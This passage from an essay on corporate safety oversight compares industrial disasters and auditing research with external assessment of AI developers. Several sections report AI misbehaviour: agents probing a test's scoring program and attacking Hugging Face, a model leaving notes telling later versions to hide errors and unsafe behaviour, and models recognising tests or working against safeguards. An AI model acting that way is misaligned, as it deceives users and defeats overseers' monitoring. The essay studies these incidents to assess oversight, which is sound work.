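The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. A company can replace a few managers who behaved badly, but if careful people slowly lowered their standards, their replacements may do the same. NASA's later history supports Vaughan. NASA redesigned the boosters and strengthened its safety staff, but then grew used to pieces of insulating foam hitting the shuttle. In 2003 a piece damaged Columbia's wing, and seven more astronauts died. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board modeled its Texas City investigation on the Columbia inquiry because it wanted to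 look beyond the operators who had overfilled the tower.

### Why disasters are a biased sample

Boeing, BP and Thiokol are cited because they failed, so their cases are poor evidence that internal checks hardly ever work. If an engineer at another company had persuaded her managers to postpone a launch and no accident had followed, nobody would have appointed a presidential commission to investigate.

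Suppose 900 companies have a board safety committee and 100 do not, and in one year nine of the first group and three of the second have a disaster. The disaster rate is 1% with a committee and 3% without one. An investigator who studies only the 12 disasters will find a committee in nine of them, or 75%, and might conclude that such committees are useless. Even the difference in rates would not prove that the committees prevented disasters, because cautious companies may be more likely to have them, as with the cautious banks that hired powerful risk officers.

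BP's own auditors reviewed 35 audits from around the company and found weak leadership and accountability in 28 business units. Weak leadership may well have been a cause of the Texas City explosion, and an investigator who visited afterwards would naturally see it as one. But the great majority of the units with that problem had no such explosion that year, so it can't have been a very precise warning.

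Thiokol's engineers made a version of this mistake on the night before the launch. They and NASA's managers looked at the temperatures of flights with damaged seals. Some of those flights had been cold and some warm, so temperature did not seem to matter much. They left out the flights without damage, nearly all of which had been warm. Including them might have saved the crew, because it would have shown that all four launches with joints below 65°F had damaged seals, compared with only three of about 20 warmer ones.

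A disaster can show that a particular check is not enough. BP had a board committee, internal auditors and a frank survey of its staff before the Texas City refinery explosion, so an AI company can't point to the same arrangements as proof that it is safe. But to learn how much a check reduces risk, researchers need to compare companies with and without it, and include the years without disasters.

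### The chemical industry's experiment

Responsible Care, a voluntary programme run by the chemical industry, allows such a comparison. Canada's chemical companies started it in 1985, the year after gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American trade association adopted it in 1988. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and other subjects, and reported their own progress. Unlike the nuclear operators' institute, the association did not send inspectors to grade them.

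Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (2000). They took the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government, weighted them by each chemical's toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. Members' plants improved more slowly than non-members' plants. King and Lenox argued that a programme without penalties attracts companies that want its good name but don't intend to change much.

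However, companies chose whether to join, and members may have differed from other companies in ways that affected their pollution. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to account for this in a 2013 study of plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants owned by non-members. Pollution was falling across the industry, so members' plants did not necessarily become dirtier over time.

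In a companion study the same year, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that membership in the programme reduced accidents by about 3 per 100 plants each year, or 69%, which implies a fall from roughly 4.3 to 1.3. The pollution results gave little reason to expect a benefit this large. The researchers used similar methods for the same industry and period in both studies, so it is hard to dismiss one finding and keep the other.

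A likely explanation is that accidents cost a company more than pollution does. An explosion destroys its equipment, kills its workers and stops production, whereas legal emissions mostly harm the neighbours. The pattern fits Shavell's argument about companies that do not pay for all the harm they cause. If the pattern holds for AI, developers will probably be fairly good at preventing failures that lose them customers, such as agents deleting a client's files, and worse at preventing harm to people who are not customers.

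Both 2013 estimates depend on how well the researchers accounted for companies choosing whether to join. Most of the accidents they counted were much smaller than Bhopal, and a programme might prevent many fires and leaks without making a rare catastrophe much less likely, as BP's improving injury rate showed.

The American association later made outside certification a condition of membership, and companies had to obtain their first certificates by the end of 2007. Members could no longer just report that they were following the codes, because an outside auditor had to visit and check. These three studies can't be used to judge whether this reduced pollution or accidents, because their data end in 2001 or earlier. The certificate covers a company's management system, so an auditor can confirm that a plant has a procedure for inspecting its valves without establishing that the valves will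 hold.

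## Can outsiders verify what a company says about its own safety?

Suppose the invented company's safety committee hears about the disabled logs on the day of the failed test and blocks the launch until engineers fix the fault two months later. The public sees only a new model and a statement that the company tested it rigorously. A competitor with no committee can publish the same statement about a model that nobody held back. Outsiders can't tell the two companies apart, so the careful one loses two months of sales without gaining any trust.

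Companies choose what to publish about themselves, and some of the most useful evidence about OpenAI's internal checks came from people who had to answer questions under oath. In Elon Musk's lawsuit, Zico Kolter revealed that the safety committee had twice requested delays, and Mira Murati contradicted Altman about a safety review. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI disputes the lawsuit, and the public can't yet check that number against the company's records.

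For years, developers have let outsiders test their models, but usually only the finished version, shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, identifies three weaknesses in this approach. A model may do serious damage inside the company long before its release. Much of the danger depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. The model may also recognise that it is being tested. The paper concludes that developers need embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside an AI company with continuing access to some of its systems and staff.

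### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the attack on its premises: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work. The investigators spent six days on site. They had two days at first, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and OpenAI later invited them back twice.

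The investigators had very little time for the amount of material. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on their improvised message board. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take about 580 hours, and three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144. The investigators handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they admitted was far worse than that of human researchers. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the output of the agents doing the analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

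The investigation still added to OpenAI's first explanation that its agents had been looking for answers to a test. METR judged that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal its answers. The difference matters because a company can hide a test's answers fairly easily, but agents in training always earn their rewards from some kind of scoring system. A tendency to investigate the scorer could therefore cause trouble in almost any exercise.

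The investigators concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July. Their scope excluded earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own inquiry, and its plans to fix the problem. They therefore learned a good deal about the agents but did not try to find out why staff had let a suspicious test continue in June, or whether anyone had told the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

METR published that report itself. OpenAI kept tighter control over another review, in which METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers' company-issued devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary.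 OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed. If they had found ten faults and OpenAI had cut the worst three, a reader would have seen seven and had no reason to suspect more.

METR had accepted a similar arrangement earlier in the year, when it assessed the most capable internal models of several developers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company received a private report and approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. The developers might not have taken part on any other terms. But because they could withhold non-public facts, the published report is better evidence of the problems it mentions than of the absence of others.

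### "Employee-like access"

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as its employees. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. A few weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. In their open letter, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI not to use their firing as a pretext for giving outside auditors less access. One of them, Mikita Balesni, later said that during his last week there he saw auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why this was happening when Altman had already promised far more, and nobody had a good answer. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces his account in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

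OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Transluce and Apollo evaluate AI systems, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. The table gives the main terms OpenAI and the assessors have announced.

| Assessor | What it will study | What it may see | Which staff it may speak to | What it may publish |
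| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Those OpenAI has authorised | Two reports, after redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, records of its behaviour and monitoring records | No staff access described | Findings, after redactions |
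| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, their reasoning, selected tests and safety documents | Researchers OpenAI has approved | A report on released models only, after redactions |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Findings as the work progresses |

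UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that, while training GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found the model had begun leaving notes advising later versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Apollo planned to send six researchers to OpenAI for four months to assess safety. OpenAI may withhold information from them for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it looks bad.

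Restrictions on talking to staff may do more harm than restrictions on data, because assessors often don't know what to ask for until somebody tells them. Apollo may suggest employees to interview, but if someone OpenAI has not approved approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. At the invented company, an approved list would probably have included the managers who kept quiet for nine days but not the engineer who phoned a director about the disabled logs.

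Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can report this if it finds evidence in the logs. If Apollo can't get the logs and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from false rumours but makes it harder to report problems that left no record.

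Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project due to begin in early December. OpenAI covers the computing costs, but Transluce accepts no other payment from it. Transluce will list the access it asked for and whether OpenAI granted it, but it can't publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. One of the models in the attack on Hugging Face was an unreleased research prototype, so if Transluce found the same behaviour in a similar model, it could not tell the public.

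Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the SSC and can take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee. This could improve OpenAI's internal check even if outsiders learn little, because the committee would hear about weak tests from people who don't work for the managers it oversees. The committee would still have to act, and the public might not know whether it had.

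### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

The assessors' terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed in October. METR had asked for access to training code and simulation tools comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. Tomek Korbak, another of the dismissed researchers, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to walk back quietly.

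OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no settled standards, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving outsiders deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That seems true, and six weeks of looking at a model's unedited reasoning is much better than none. But this access isn't what Altman promised, and OpenAI could have acknowledged that.

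Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the most important gap for anyone judging the company's governance, because the four groups may discover that a model is deceptive or a test is poor without discovering that a manager ignored the test or that nobody told the board. Gomez and colleagues found the same gap across the industry a year earlier.

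Apollo and OpenAI were soon publicly disputing the scope of the assessment. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted it as "one part of one model's training". The project announced in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also covered testing and the use of models inside OpenAI. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reported that OpenAI called Meinke's claim a mischaracterisation. An OpenAI employee replied that the part in question was the full training run of a frontier model, according to Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026).

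Both descriptions could be accurate. A full training run provides a lot of evidence, but Apollo can't tell from it how the finished model behaves when thousands of copies work inside OpenAI. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Outsiders know about the dispute because OpenAI had agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the limits of its work. METR and Redwood had no similar right over redactions in the summer, so the newer terms are better on this point.

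GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate disagreements. It also recommends that assessors cover security controls on AI agents as well as monitoring and alignment. OpenAI's projects are short, although Transluce expects to return in early 2027 for about eight weeks to study how test results affect release decisions. Outsiders could learn more about OpenAI's governance from that second visit than from anything in the first round.

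Anthropic still promises more than OpenAI's assessors got, but OpenAI's promise looked just as generous until the assessors published their terms. To judge whether Anthropic is more open, outsiders would need to know what METR asked to see, what Anthropic refused, and whether METR could publish a damaging conclusion even if Anthropic objected.

### Why it matters who pays the auditor

In many countries, companies that must be audited choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who reports too many problems may lose the client. Economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in 2013.

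Gujarat required certain factories to hire an outside auditor to measure their air and water pollution. Economists working with the state's pollution regulator randomly kept about half of 473 such plants under the old system. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, so a plant could neither choose its auditor nor withhold payment. In the second year, these auditors could also earn more for accuracy. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some of the plants.

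The audits under the old system were nearly useless. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, tiny particles that damage the lungs, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Of every 100 plants, 93 passed, and at least 52 of those were over the limit. A plant that passed its audit was therefore almost as likely to be over the limit as one picked at random.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on a combined measure of several pollutants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most reason to fear that the regulator would shut them down.

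The economists changed several things at once, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from how auditors were paid and how much from the fear of a second measurement. It does show that honest auditing is possible with largely the same profession and the same factories. It also supports the lesson of Peach Bottom, that reports from outsiders have more effect when an authority can act on them.

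METR and Transluce avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing OpenAI's money. But OpenAI still chose them and approved the people Transluce sent, and it decides what they see. An assessor that hopes to return next year with better access has a reason to be tactful, even if it is unpaid. Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. The main readers of its work will be OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which suggests that it values its independence, but OpenAI's attempt to buy it still puts it in an awkward position as an assessor.

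A version of the Gujarat scheme for AI would have developers pay into a common fund and a public body assign the assessors. A second team would then repeat part of each assessment. Few organisations have the skills, so the same assessors would repeatedly assess the same few companies. Repeating the work would also be harder than remeasuring smoke, because researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a model is deceptive. A second team could at least repeat the searches of company records and check whether it found the same incidents.

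Better auditing methods are starting to appear. AVERI, an institute that former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, has proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of frontier developers. The lowest is a time-limited audit, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. OpenAI's pilots would be near the bottom of that scale. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a testing method that hides the evaluator's questions from Google, so Google can't train a model to pass them.

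### What the law compels

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment before releasing a new frontier model, and to say how much outside evaluators were involved, though it can comply by reporting that none were. The developer must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, but the public has no right to see them.

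The law's most useful rule for outsiders may be its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. A company that calls its safeguards effective when its own tests show otherwise could face a penalty, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. A developer that removes trade secrets from a document it must publish has to describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. METR and Redwood could tell readers less than this about their review of OpenAI's monitoring.

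Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act will depend mostly on what developers say about themselves when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, deal with the auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general authorise private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers with a certificate some protection from injury lawsuits. If these bodies competed for developers' fees, they would have much the same reason to be lenient as Gujarat's auditors had. AB 1405 would make AI auditors register with the state and let people report their misconduct. Companies could still choose a lenient auditor, though registration can help the state punish dishonest ones.

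The European Union has much stronger powers. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, appoint independent experts to test a model and ask for access to the source code. It can restrict a model or order it withdrawn from the European market, and fine the developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's revenue were $17 billion every quarter, as it was in the third quarter of 2026, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, or 2,000 times California's maximum for a single violation. It is less certain that these powers cover a model that an American company uses only in its own offices, which is where the attack on Hugging Face began.

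The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court.

OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but notes that OpenAI cited the accord without mentioning Altman's earlier and much stronger promise. A voluntary agreement can therefore give a company an easier standard to meet. The accord might still gain some indirect legal force, because a developer that falsely claimed to follow it could be making a misleading statement under California's law.

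OpenAI has also published principles for its assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they include giving the company time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers commonly allow this because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. But a fixed deadline matters, because a company that decides when a problem is fixed can delay bad news until after a launch.

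### Could insurers enforce safety standards?

Insurers can inspect a company without a new law. They can refuse cover, charge a careless customer more or require certain precautions, and they lose money if the company fools them. Nuclear insurers used the industry's own inspection reports in this way.

But insurers can only put pressure on developers they cover, and Anthropic has warned that it may lack adequate cover. CBS News links this to insurers' inexperience with AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several insurers, including WR Berkley and Great American, had asked American regulators for permission to sell policies that exclude claims involving AI.

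Limited cover also gives an insurer limited reason to prevent a catastrophe. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one of its sources disputed the figure. Suppose the invented developer had such a policy when it released its model with a 0.1% chance of a $100 trillion disaster. The insurer's expected loss would be $300,000. Testing that halved the risk would reduce expected losses by $150,000 for the insurer and $50 billion for the world. If that testing cost $1 billion, the insurer would not insist on it.

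Insurers are better placed to reduce smaller and more frequent harms, such as leaked customer data or agents that delete a client's files. Insurers would soon learn from claims which developers were careless. Some precautions against these harms, such as better monitoring of agents, might also make a catastrophe less likely. A government could also require every frontier developer to carry, say, $10 billion of cover, if insurers would sell it. Halving the risk would then be worth $5 million to the insurer for each release, enough to pay for several embedded assessors but not for the $1 billion of testing.
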